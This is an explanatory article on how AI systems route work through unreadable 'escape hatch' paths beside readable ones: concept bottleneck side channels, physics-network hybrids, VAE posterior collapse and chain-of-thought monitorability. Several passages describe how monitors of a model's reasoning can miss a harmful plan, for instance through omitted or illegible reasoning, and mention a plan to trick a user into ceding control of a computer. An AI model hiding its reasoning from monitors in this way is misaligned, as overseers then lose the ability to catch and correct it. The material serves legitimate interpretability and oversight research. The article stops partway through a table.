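# Opaque escape hatches in structured AI systems and their effect on legibility

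## What an opaque escape hatch is

In an AI system, an opaque escape hatch is a route that people cannot read, placed beside one that they can. The term covers mechanisms as different as a few extra numbers in an image classifier and the unwritten computation inside a language model. An escape hatch is easiest to see in a bird classifier.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a neural network to identify 200 species of bird from photographs in two stages. The first stage, g, takes a photograph x and estimates 112 attributes that a birder would recognise, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second stage, f, picks the species from those estimates alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)) and f never receives x. A user who doubts an answer can look at the attributes, correct a wrong one and see whether the predicted species changes. A model with this layout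 is called a concept bottleneck model, where a "concept" is any property that people have named.

The layout works only as well as the list of concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 to imitate the usual case, in which nobody has labelled everything that matters. They then gave the model 20 more unlabelled yes-or-no values, which the second stage receives alongside the 22 attributes. In training, the model learns to use these values for whatever helps it tell species apart. One might track the shape of the tail, the water behind a duck, or a mixture of the two that has no name.

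The 22 attributes are the legible path, the part of a system whose intermediate steps a person can read and check. The 20 unlabelled values are an opaque path, a route from input to output whose intermediate states have no agreed human meaning. An escape hatch is an opaque path offered alongside a legible one, usually to handle what the legible path cannot. The opaque share is the fraction of a system's decisions that depend on the opaque path.

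Measuring how much a system's answers depend on an opaque channel requires a procedure. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) compares a model's normal answers with the answers it gives when the extra channel carries no information about the input. The fraction of answers that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score, so one minus the score is an opaque share. If 60% of the answers stay the same, the opaque share is 40%. This can understate the dependence, because on a yes-or-no task many answers would stay the same by chance. Other kinds of system need other procedures, and shares from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted the same thing.

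### Why designers add one

The term "escape hatch" comes from programming. *Programming Language Escape Hatches* (2025), a post in the newsletter Computer Things, defines it as a feature that deliberately breaks a language's own basic assumptions so that programmers can do more with the language. Its main example is Rust, whose rules prevent many common memory errors but also prevent some necessary tasks, such as calling a function written in C. For these tasks, programmers have to write "unsafe" Rust, which lifts some of the prohibitions. A 2021 post on the website of the programming language Futhark discusses Brian Kernighan's older criticism of Pascal, which had strict and mostly helpful rules but gave programmers no way around them when a program needed one.

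Designers of AI systems have much the same motive. Some systems rely on a list of concepts. These lists are incomplete, and completing them costs money because a person or another model has to label every training example. Other systems translate a question into logic and pass it to a solver. If the translation doesn't follow the solver's grammar, the solver can't process it, so a designer who wants an answer to every question will send those questions to an ordinary neural network.

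An agent is a language model, a network trained to continue text, whose output also triggers actions. These actions include using tools, browsing the internet, and writing and running code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). A designer can restrict an agent to typed actions, a fixed menu in which "send email" has slots for the recipient and the text. Designers can't foresee every action an agent will need, so many agents can also run whatever code they write. Code is a borderline case of opacity because a programmer can read it given time, but an overseer learns much less from a log entry that records only "ran a script" than from a typed action with its slots filled in.

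Then there is running cost. Written reasoning takes time and computing power, and a system that may skip it is cheaper to run.

A Rust programmer chooses when to use the escape hatch and marks each use with a keyword that colleagues can search for. The comparison with neural networks fails here, because training determines how much computation goes through the hatch and no keyword marks its use.

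### How training decides what goes where

Training by gradient descent starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on labelled examples. The procedure calculates which way to change each adjustable number in the network to lower the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Anything the loss leaves out has no direct effect on the result. In Koh and colleagues' joint version of the bird classifier, the loss is the error on the species plus a weighted error on the attributes. If unlabelled values are added to such a model, the loss still has no term for how much the answer depends on them. Marcou and colleagues warn that if the added pathway comes to dominate, correcting a concept may hardly affect the answer, and they add a term to their own loss to counter this.

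Language models first learn by gradient descent on text, and many then go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

Many of these models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) describes it as a scratch pad where the model can pass notes to itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that outcome-based training treats these notes much as it treats the network's activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. Training grades neither directly and changes both only in so far as they help to produce a rewarded answer. The notes are in readable English largely because the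 model was first trained on human text, and Korbak and colleagues worry that much longer reinforcement learning could erode that readability.

### Three ways around the readable step

A side channel is an opaque path that runs alongside the legible path and feeds the same output, like the 20 extra values in the bird classifier. Designers hope that the channel will carry only information the concepts lack, but the design doesn't guarantee this. Zabounidis and colleagues note in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) that the channel can also encode information the concepts already contain. A user might then correct "black wings" to "brown wings" and still get "crow", because the unlabelled values also indicate a crow. Language models have a side channel that nobody added, because activations can carry a conclusion from the question to the answer without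 it appearing in the chain of thought.

A router sends each input down one path or the other. In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018), every input goes first to a model that people can read, and a black box, which people cannot read, handles the rest. That paper and the later *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) both define "transparency" as the percentage of the data that the readable model processes. If a set of rules settles 700 of 1,000 loan applications, transparency is 70% and the opaque share is 30%. Transparency is easy to measure this way because each input is decided on only one path. Designers can also adjust it, and *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) presents a method that gives users precise control over it. The percentage does not explain why a given case went down one path, and the reason may itself be unreadable if the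 router is a neural network.

The remaining possibility is leakage, in which a legible variable carries information beyond what its label says. It is harder to spot because every answer still passes through the readable step. Koh and colleagues' joint model allows leakage because the species error also affects how the attribute estimates are trained, and those estimates are graded scores rather than plain yes or no. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the model learns to score that attribute at 0.80 for one and 0.95 for the other. A reader sees "black wings" for both, but the second stage can use the difference in scores to tell the species apart.

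Joint training cut the species error to 19.9%, from 24.0% for a version whose two stages learned separately. This doesn't prove leakage, because some of the gain may have come from slightly better attribute estimates, whose average error fell from 3.4% to 3.1%. The two explanations look alike from outside, and the model has no side channel that could be cut off to test them. In a chain of thought, the equivalent of leakage would be words that have taken on private meanings. Korbak and colleagues can imagine this happening, but they think current models mostly use words the way people do.

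### What legibility leaves out

Researchers do not agree on what "legible" means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several incompatible definitions, including one based on whether a weaker model can catch a bad answer and another based on whether a human can follow the text. The second is closest to the sense used here. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rates it on a five-point scale and uses a separate scale for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A text can easily have one without the other. For example, a complete proof in a language the user does not know has full coverage but is not legible, while a clear page that skips the decisive step is legible but lacks coverage.

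Neither scale measures the quality of the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues count confused reasoning as legible if a reader can follow it. A less legible system can also be more accurate. In Koh and colleagues' test, an ordinary network with no attribute stage misidentified 17.5% of the birds, fewer than any of their three bottleneck versions. So a system may well become more accurate as it sends more work down its opaque path, and a rising accuracy score will not show that more of the work has become opaque.

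Legibility is also separate from safety. A chain of thought that explains step by step how to trick a user into giving up control of a computer is legible. Legibility gives a monitor a chance to catch the plan, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways the monitor can miss it: the text omits the relevant information, includes it in a form that readers cannot follow, or states it plainly but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. Of the three, omission is the one that points to an opaque path. Because text can omit relevant information, harmless-looking text is weak evidence of harmlessness, at least on tasks that a model can do without writing anything down.

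A legible path also differs from an explanation supplied afterwards. Many methods describe a finished black box's behaviour in human terms, but the description plays no part in producing the answer. The attributes in a concept bottleneck do help produce the answer, so editing them can change the predicted species. A chain of thought can be like either one, depending on the task. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, but Emmons and colleagues caution that on easy problems the text may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real computation.

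A readable formula can mislead in a similar way. Debot and Marra describe a model whose last stage is a simple weighted sum that anyone can inspect, but one unlabelled value in the sum already holds the finished answer. A reader who inspects the sum learns only that the answer came from that value.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis being tested is that the opaque share grows during training. If S(t) is the share after t training steps, calculated with the same measure on the same inputs each time, then S(t) should rise with t. The comparison should begin once the legible path has started to work, because a barely trained model's outputs are mostly guesses, and its dependence on either path means little.

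A share that stays flat or falls under continued training would count against the hypothesis. So would a rise that disappears when the inputs are held fixed, because an unchanged router will use its fallback more often when the questions get harder. A rise that levels off would be harder to interpret. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) reports that its side channel, which was randomly switched off during training to limit its use, mainly supports classes that the concepts cannot predict, as intended. If the channel's share grew during training but stopped once it covered those classes, the hypothesis would be technically correct, but few people would object to the growth.

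Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy used the side channel heavily, even where the concepts were sufficient. But they measured finished models, so their results don't show how that use developed. It could have grown gradually, become heavy in the first pass through the data, or peaked early and declined. Only measurements at several points in training can distinguish these possibilities. Dhoot takes this approach in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, tracing across training stages how the language model OLMo-3 follows hints and whether it acknowledges them in its written reasoning.

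Most of the evidence on large language models compares one finished system with another, and it has shifted within a year. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor, based on two proxies that it calls imperfect. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release testing that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Successive models differ in size, data and design as well as in how long they trained, so a trend across them is only indirect evidence about S(t). One of OpenAI's proxies is how well a model solves problems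 when it may not write out its reasoning. A higher score means that the hatch has become wider, but it doesn't measure how often the model uses the hatch when it is free to write.

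## Why training can move work to the opaque path

A system's reliance on its escape hatch depends on what training rewards, and it can develop without anyone intending it. Two models small enough to work through by hand both produce this reliance, but the opaque share grows steadily over time in only one of them.

### Two paths that add up to one answer

Suppose a system has to predict the number 1. Its prediction is a × 1 + b × 3, where a × 1 comes from the legible path and b × 3 from the opaque path. Training adjusts a and b, which both start at zero. A change in b moves the prediction three times as far as the same change in a. The factor of 3 roughly represents a flexible network's ability to reduce the error faster than a fixed rule can.

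The loss is the squared error, (a + 3b − 1)². Its slope with respect to a is 2(a + 3b − 1), and its slope with respect to b is three times that. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes b three times as much as a, and since both started at zero, b always equals 3a. The error is zero when a + 3(3a) = 1, which gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The legible path then supplies 0.1 of the answer and the opaque path 0.9.

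The legible path could have supplied all of it, because a = 1 and b = 0 also gives zero error. So does every other pair for which a + 3b = 1, so the loss is the same for all of them. Gradient descent ends at the pair nearest its starting point. The error there is zero, so a stops increasing. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that pulls every adjustable number towards zero, would not help, because it also favours b = 3a.

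If the opaque path's multiplier is k instead of 3, its share of the answer is k²/(1 + k²). A multiplier of 1 gives an even split, and a multiplier of one third leaves the opaque path with 10%. The multiplier is squared because it both makes b grow faster and makes each unit of b contribute more.

In this model the opaque share is 90% after the first step and stays there, so the system relies heavily on its opaque path but doesn't drift towards it. Drift does occur if a designer trains the legible path alone until a = 0.5 and then switches on the opaque path. The two paths divide the remaining error in the same 10-to-90 proportion, so training ends with 0.55 from the legible path and 0.45 from the opaque one, and the opaque share has risen from zero to 45%. If the designer had trained the legible path all the way to a = 1, the opaque path would have had no error left to learn from, and b would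 have stayed at zero.

### A router that learns from success

In the other model, a router picks the opaque path with probability p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) is the logistic function of a single learned number w. Suppose the opaque path succeeds 80% of the time and the legible path 70%. The expected reward is 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), and its slope with respect to w is p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.7). The difference in success rates determines whether training raises or lowers w, while p(1 − p) affects only how fast w changes.

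At p = 0.5, the slope is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Starting there with a step size of 1, the router takes about 130 steps to reach p = 0.9 and about 1,100 to reach 0.99. By then, the success rate has risen from 75% to almost 80%, and the opaque share of inputs has risen from half to nearly all.

If the opaque path succeeded 70.1% of the time and the legible path 70%, the router would still end up sending almost all work down the opaque path, but it would need a hundred times as many training steps. The router also drifts towards the opaque path if both paths succeed equally often and the reward deducts 0.02 for the time that readable steps take. A bonus of 0.15 for using the legible path would reverse the original drift, because it is larger than the 0.1 difference in success.

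So far the success rates have stayed fixed, but a path that handles more inputs usually gets more training too. Suppose the legible path could reach 95% with enough training, while the opaque path cannot exceed 85%. Suppose also that each training step closes 0.1% of the gap between a path's success rate and its ceiling, multiplied by the fraction of inputs that the path handles. After 1,000 steps, the router sends about 99% of inputs to the opaque path, which now succeeds 83% of the time. The legible path has improved only from 70% to 71% because it handled too few inputs to get much training.

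If both paths learn a hundred times faster, the outcome reverses. The legible path overtakes the opaque one after about 15 steps, when the router has hardly changed, and the router then shifts towards the legible path. The outcome depends on whether the router settles on a path before both have finished learning. These results are only calculations from a model, and real routers may have protections that the model lacks.

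### When the drift should stop or reverse

Training moves work to the opaque path only if that path has some advantage and the objective gives legibility no weight, or too little to cancel that advantage. The opaque path might fit patterns that the legible path can't, learn faster or use fewer resources.

Drift toward the opaque path stops when there is no error left to remove. It can also stop when each path is handling the cases it does better. A router that looks at the input has, in effect, a separate p for each kind of case. If rules do better on simple loan applications and a network does better on complicated ones, the opaque share should settle at the proportion of complicated applications.

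Penalising the opaque path can reverse the drift. In the two-path model, if the loss includes even a tiny penalty on b², then a = 1 and b = 0 becomes the only pair with zero loss. Training would still move quickly towards a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 at first, because the prediction error is much larger than the penalty, and would then move slowly towards a = 1 and b = 0. The opaque share would start high and fall slowly, so an early measurement could be badly misleading. The penalty can also be too strong. In *Hybrid Neural Network Augmented Physics-based Models for Nonlinear Filtering*, Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues (2022) explain that a network attached to a physical model may overpower the physics if there is no penalty, and contributes nothing if the penalty is unlimited.

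### Physical equations with a neural network attached

Engineers have been building models similar to the two-path model for decades. They write down the equation they know, add a learned component for whatever it leaves out, and often train the two together. The equation is legible because its parameters have physical meanings, such as the frequency of a pendulum. These systems make a good test because researchers often know a parameter's true value, so they can check whether the legible path's parameters still have their labeled meanings after training.

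Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* that the division between equation and network is generally not unique, and that the network could capture everything. For example, the designer of a model of a pendulum slowed by friction might know that gravity's pull is proportional to the sine of the angle, but not that the factor is 4, and leave friction to the network. If training sets the factor to 1, the network can learn the missing 3 times the sine along with the friction, and the predictions will be the same, as they would be with any other factor.

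*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) gives the clearest version of the general argument. For each value of the physical parameter θ, let J(θ) be the lowest loss that adjusting the network alone can reach. If the network is flexible enough to make up for any θ, then J(θ) is about equally low everywhere, and minimising it does not pick out a value. The parameter is then "unidentifiable", even if the same data would have determined it using the equation alone. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti et al., 2026) adds that the network's internal variables are unidentifiable too, because a flexible network can rearrange them without changing its fit to the data.

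In Takeishi's wind-tunnel experiment, prediction accuracy did not show how well the model had estimated its physical parameter. The model predicts air pressure from the loads on two fans and the position of a hatch, using real measurements and an equation that omits the hatch. When it was trained essentially for accuracy alone, its estimate was off from the reference value by 0.696. With a penalty that kept the full model close to a physics-only version, the estimate was off by 0.044. Yet the errors in predicted pressure were nearly the same, at 53.1 and 52.8 respectively.

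Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, had found much the same in simulations. Their model compresses a recording of a pendulum into a few numbers, one of which is supposed to be its frequency, and then rebuilds the recording. Adding penalties reduced the average error in the frequency from 1.04 to 0.229, while the reconstruction error barely changed (from 0.370 to 0.363). The physics equation probably still contributed to the unpenalised model, since a network without physics had a higher reconstruction error of 0.438. In a second simulation, of something that drifts and spreads at the same time, the unpenalised model was no more accurate than the network alone.

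Yin and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they also fitted the equations without a network. They simulated three systems: a pair of chemicals that spread and react, a damped wave and a damped pendulum. For each, they tried an equation with a term missing and a complete one. The table gives the average percentage error in the physical parameters. The "constrained network" is one that training keeps as small as the data allow.

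| System | Equation | Equation alone | With a free network | With a constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion | term missing | 67.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Wave | term missing | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Pendulum | term missing | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Reaction–diffusion | complete | 0.17 | 25.4 | 0.096 |
| Wave | complete | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pendulum | complete | 0.45 | 4.65 | 0.39 |

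The complete reaction–diffusion equation is the closest match to the two-path model. Although the equation could explain everything by itself, adding a free network raised the parameter error from 0.17% to 25.4% and worsened the forecasts. The effect is milder for the pendulum and absent for the wave equation.

When the equation in the legible path was missing a term, adding the free network made the equation's fitted parameters more accurate. If the equation is fitted alone, its parameters shift from their true values to compensate for the missing term. The free network can account for that term instead. In the reaction–diffusion case, the error fell from 67.6% to 8.4% (the paper's main text gives 6.4% for the free network). An escape hatch can therefore preserve the meaning of the legible path, at least when that path is incomplete.

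Parameter error is also a less direct measure of the opaque share than the squared size of the network's output, which Yin and colleagues report. For the complete reaction–diffusion equation, the squared output was 0.015, compared with 75 when the network had to supply the missing reactions. So the 25% parameter error came from a network that was contributing very little. In the three cases with a missing term, the free network's squared output was only 12% to 25% larger than the constrained network's, so it did more than it needed to but did not take over the equation's role.

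Sometimes the two parts partly cancel each other instead. In *PE-MHL*, Hassaballa and Lazar (2026) fitted a simple curve with the sum of a cubic polynomial and a neural network. When trained on squared error alone, the sum fitted the data, but the two parts behaved as inverses of each other and neither resembled the curve. The two-path model also has solutions like this. For example, a = −5 and b = 2 also give a total of 1. It makes little sense to ask what share of that answer is opaque, and switching off either part in a test would make that part look indispensable.

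Some of the damage may occur even without a second path. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, trained single networks, with no separate equation, on as few as 50 examples. Without a constraint, the networks' average response to some inputs did not match the known formula. Scarce data could also contribute to a wrong parameter in a hybrid.

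Testing a model in new conditions can reveal a bad division of work even when the model fits its original data well. Ye and colleagues compared their own method with the penalised method of Takeishi and Kalousis on a simulated pendulum. Both reconstructed the recordings about equally well, with errors of 0.029 for the new method and 0.027 for the older one. When they predicted the same pendulum from a different starting position, the errors were 0.069 and 1.74 respectively. The older method had recovered the physical parameter reasonably well, so its poor predictions came mostly from what its network had learned.

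The order of training matters in practice as well as in the arithmetic. In *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction*, Baier, Boukhers and Staab (2021) first fitted a physical model of a ship, then trained a network on the remaining error. Without losing accuracy, they could restrict the network's output to a range about 15% as wide as the physical model's for the ship, and about 8% as wide for a quadcopter. Small corrections can still matter a great deal because each prediction feeds into the next. Over 15 minutes, the best hybrid's predictions of the ship's position were off by 273 metres on average, compared with 1,147 metres for a separate regression model with no network.

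*Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the network's correction starts at zero alongside a working physical model. The physical model, alone or combined with the network, outperformed the purely neural models. This fits the case where a is already close to 1 before b begins to learn.

Like Debot and Marra, these physical studies all measured finished models, so they don't show how the division of labour changed during training. Researchers have tracked the use of a channel during training when studying an older problem in text generation.

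### A decoder that learns to ignore its code

Bowman and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained variational autoencoders on text. An encoder compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from it one word at a time. The decoder also receives the preceding words, which give it a way to bypass the code. The model is a precedent for the bypass but not for a loss of legibility, because the code has no agreed human meaning.

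The loss has two terms. One measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the sentence. The other, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, measures how far the code for that sentence departs from a fixed random distribution. The KL term in effect penalizes the model for putting information about the sentence into the code, and it falls to zero when the code contains none.

A strong decoder can predict many words from the ones before them. After "once upon a", it can predict "time" with little help from the code. If the code improves predictions by less than it adds to the KL term, training drives that term to zero and the decoder ignores the encoder. Researchers now call this posterior collapse. Bowman and colleagues describe it as a stable equilibrium, because almost no gradient then passes between the decoder and the encoder, and the encoder can't learn a more useful code. The legible path in the router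 example got stuck for a similar reason.

The conditions from the two small models also hold here. Bowman and colleagues note that earlier image models had much weaker decoders, which treated each pixel independently and so had to use the code. As a remedy, they gave the KL term little weight at first and raised it to full strength during training, so that the decoder could start relying on the code while the penalty for using it was still small. Ordinary dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the decoder's input words, did not help.

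The KL term also indicates how much information the code carries, and Bowman and colleagues plot it over the course of training. This is the only case here with a measurement of change during training. However, the run they plot used the remedy, which changes the weight on the KL term as training proceeds, so some of the movement comes from the changing weight.

Later work suggests that a strong decoder isn't enough to cause collapse without the KL penalty. Prokhorov and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*, controlled the size of the KL term directly and avoided collapse even with a powerful decoder. A reward that deducts something for every word of written reasoning puts a comparable penalty on a chain of thought. Many other remedies weaken the decoder instead, but according to *An Overview on Controllable Text Generation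 via Variational Auto-Encoders* (2022), a model with a weakened decoder may fail to write good continuous sentences.

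## Opaque channels beside human-named concepts

Researchers can measure use of the opaque path more directly in image classifiers with named concepts than in the physics hybrids, because they can cut that path off from the image and count how many answers change. Most studies that have tried this or something similar found that models trained in the ordinary way use the opaque path heavily, even on tasks where the named concepts are enough.

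### From a bottleneck to a side channel

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates the ordinary bottleneck with an animal picture. The model wrongly gives "two-legged" a probability of 0.9 and predicts "T. rex". When a person sets that concept to 0, the prediction changes to "cat".

With a side channel, the answer also depends on a set of unlabelled values, z, that the model computes from the picture. Debot and Marra show that many published designs share one formula:

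p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z)

Here x is the picture, c the concepts, z the channel values and y the answer. The sum runs over every combination of c and z. The last factor, p(y|c, z), is the predictor, which turns concepts and channel values into an answer.

Debot and Marra tested five designs that differ in what the channel supplies and how the predictor works. The last column of the table shows what the predictor can compute from the concepts once the channel carries no information about the picture.

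| Design | What the channel supplies | Predictor | Is the rule readable? | From concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model | a list of unlabelled numbers | neural network | no | any function |
| Concept Embedding Model | two lists of numbers per concept, mixed according to the concept's score | neural network | no | any function |
| Linear Residual Model | a list of unlabelled numbers | weighted sum | yes | weighted sums only |
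| Deep Concept Reasoner | a new logic rule for each picture | applies the rule | yes | about as much as a weighted sum |
| Concept Memory Reasoner | a choice from a stored set of learned rules | applies the chosen rule | yes | more with each extra rule |

In the two rule-based designs, a neural network picks the logic rule that the channel supplies. The channel doesn't look like a bypass because the rule is about named concepts. Suppose all five concepts in a Deep Concept Reasoner are true, and the channel supplies the rule "yes if all five are true". The answer is yes, but it would also be yes under "yes if the first two are true", or under a rule that ignores the concepts and always answers yes. A reader can check that the model applied the rule correctly but can't tell why the network picked that one.

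### Counting the answers that change

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of answers that stay the same when the channel carries no information about the picture. To remove this information, Debot and Marra run the model in "bottleneck mode", drawing the channel's value z from a distribution p(z) that is the same for every picture.

A score calculated from a finite test set is an estimate. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance of an error of ε or more at 2e^(−2nε²) for n test cases. Setting that bound to 5% with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A measured score of 60% therefore has a margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way. The paper gives an interval of 58% to 62%, but by the same formula a margin of 2 points requires about 4,600 test cases.

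The choice of p(z) is a bigger source of uncertainty than sampling. For models trained only for accuracy, whose channel is a list of numbers, Debot and Marra substitute the average list over the training pictures. That average may not resemble any list the predictor received in training, so some answers may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the predictor needed the picture's own z. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make it a formal condition of a faithful explanation that training prepared the model for any altered state used in a test. Debot and Marra's accuracy-only models don't meet this condition, but the models they trained with a penalty on channel use do, because they learned a suitable p(z) during training. This could explain some of the difference in SIS between the two groups.

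### Reliance after training for accuracy

Debot and Marra used two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for facial attributes such as blond hair. The models had to predict whether each person was male, young and attractive, using the remaining attributes as concepts. Those attributes don't fully determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the identities of the digits, which are enough to compute the sum.

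Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both datasets, though the paper plots the scores without listing their values. On CelebA, a designer would want some use of the channel because the attributes leave out information. On MNIST-Addition, the predictors in the Concept Residual Model and the Concept Embedding Model could have learned to add the two digits, yet the models still used the channel heavily. Both models reached high accuracy without it when the training loss penalized channel use, so the reliance was avoidable.

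The CelebA results suggest that much of the reliance on the unlabelled channel was avoidable there too. The most accurate Linear Residual Model trained without the penalty scored 84.94%, and many of the largest weights in its formula for "young" belonged to unlabelled channel values. The most accurate one trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, and its large weights belonged to attributes such as gray hair.

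A likely reason is that the training procedure favoured the channel. To prevent leakage, Debot and Marra rounded each concept estimate to yes or no and did not let errors on the final answer adjust the concept detectors. This left the channel as the only input to the predictor that could adapt to the task. As in the two-path model above, the channel could keep reducing the error while the concepts did not change.

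This can't be the whole explanation, because *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar result for models whose concept detectors did learn from errors on the final answer. The paper's measure, Concept Channel Importance, splits the credit for reducing the loss between the concepts and the side channel. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.6, the channel alone by 0.9 and both together by 1.0. The concepts contribute 0.6 if they are added first, but only 0.1 if they are added after the channel. Their credit is the average, 0.35, and the channel's is 0.65, so Concept Channel Importance is 35%.

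Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, who devised the measure, want it to stay above 50%. Models trained with almost no dropout on the side channel, which is close to ordinary training, fell below that. Removing concepts also lowered the measure. On the bird photographs, with the channel switched off in 10% of training steps, it fell below 50% once they removed about 40% of the concepts.

They also ran a simpler test on the same models, shuffling one path's values among the test pictures and recording how much accuracy fell. In every dataset, the concepts needed more dropout to become the more important path under this test than under Concept Channel Importance. On a set of clothing pictures, the opaque channel remained more important by the shuffling test until the dropout rate reached about 0.3 with complete concepts and about 0.75 with incomplete ones. Whether a model counts as mainly concept-based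 can therefore depend on the measure, even among reasonable ones.

### When a readable rule needs an unreadable channel

The three designs with readable rules had a different problem on MNIST-Addition. They could be very accurate while depending completely on the channel, or very inaccurate without depending on it. Debot and Marra explain why using the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two concepts is true.

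Suppose the predictor is a weighted sum, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b, and answers yes when the total is above zero. Each concept is 1 if true and 0 if false. Exclusive-or then requires four things:

- With both concepts false, the answer is no, so b ≤ 0.
- With only the first true, the answer is yes, so w₁ + b > 0.
- With only the second true, the answer is yes, so w₂ + b > 0.
- With both true, the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

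Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, so it is also positive, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, even though the two concepts fully determine the answer.

A side channel can solve this with two values, z₁ and z₂. Let z₁ be 1 when only the first concept is true, let z₂ be 1 when only the second is, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 is positive when exactly one concept is true and negative otherwise, so the model is always correct, and the concepts can have weights of zero. A small neural network in place of the weighted sum could have computed exclusive-or from the concepts without a side channel.

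The example also shows that SIS can understate how much a model relies on its channel. If the four combinations are equally common, z₁ and z₂ each average 0.25. Putting those averages into the formula gives exactly zero, so in bottleneck mode the model always answers no. This matches its default answers in two of the four cases, for an SIS of 50%, although the channel alone determined every default answer.

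Adding digits has the same problem when each possible sum has its own yes-or-no test, as in the Linear Residual Model. The test for "the sum is 8" must accept the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) and reject (3, 3) and (5, 5). A weighted sum gives the two accepted pairs the same combined total as the two rejected pairs, because both sets have one 3 and one 5 in each position. The accepted pairs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the rejected pairs are both at or below it.

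The Concept Memory Reasoner can in principle avoid this, because a large enough set of rules can list every pair of digits. Debot and Marra traced its failure to how it learned its rules. When they supplied rules from a decision tree, a standard method for learning chains of yes-or-no questions, the model became almost perfectly accurate and depended very little on the channel. So a model may depend on its channel because the legible path can't express the answer, or because training didn't find an answer that the path could express. In the second case, only a better way of learning the rules helps.

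Debot and Marra use these results to distinguish two properties that are often both called "interpretable." A prediction has *representation interpretability* if it depends only on variables that people can read. A neural network that works only from named concepts meets this condition, even though people can't read how it combines them. A model has *functional interpretability* if people can read the rule that combines its variables. The weighted sum for exclusive-or has such a rule, but its variables are unreadable. When the task is complicated, requiring a simple rule can shift computation into the opaque channel.

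### Why corrections are weak evidence

Researchers usually check a concept model by correcting its concepts and seeing whether its answers improve. Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel would stop such corrections from working, and Havasi and colleagues tested this. One task was to predict a hospital patient's early warning score, a number from 0 to 15 based on vital signs, from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They trained some models with only part of the concept list plus a side channel. Corrections helped these models exactly as much as they helped a model trained on the full list without a channel. On bird photographs, corrections helped less when the model had only one or two groups of concepts, but this difference soon disappeared as the researchers added more groups.

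This is evidence that a model with a side channel can still respond to users' corrections. It doesn't show that the model's answers are independent of the channel, because a predictor can use both the channel and the concepts. For example, the channel may rule out 198 of the 200 species and leave the other two nearly tied. Even a small weight on the concepts will then decide between them, so correcting the concepts will raise accuracy.

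In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis and colleagues added tests that can detect this. Besides supplying the true concepts, they replaced a picture's concepts with those of another random picture, and separately gave the channel random values. A model that works from a complete set of concepts should fail when given the wrong concepts and be unaffected by random values in the channel. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a plain bottleneck and for a model with an ordinary side channel.

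| Task | Model | Unaltered | True concepts | Random concepts | Random channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, complete concepts | bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Birds, complete concepts | with channel | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
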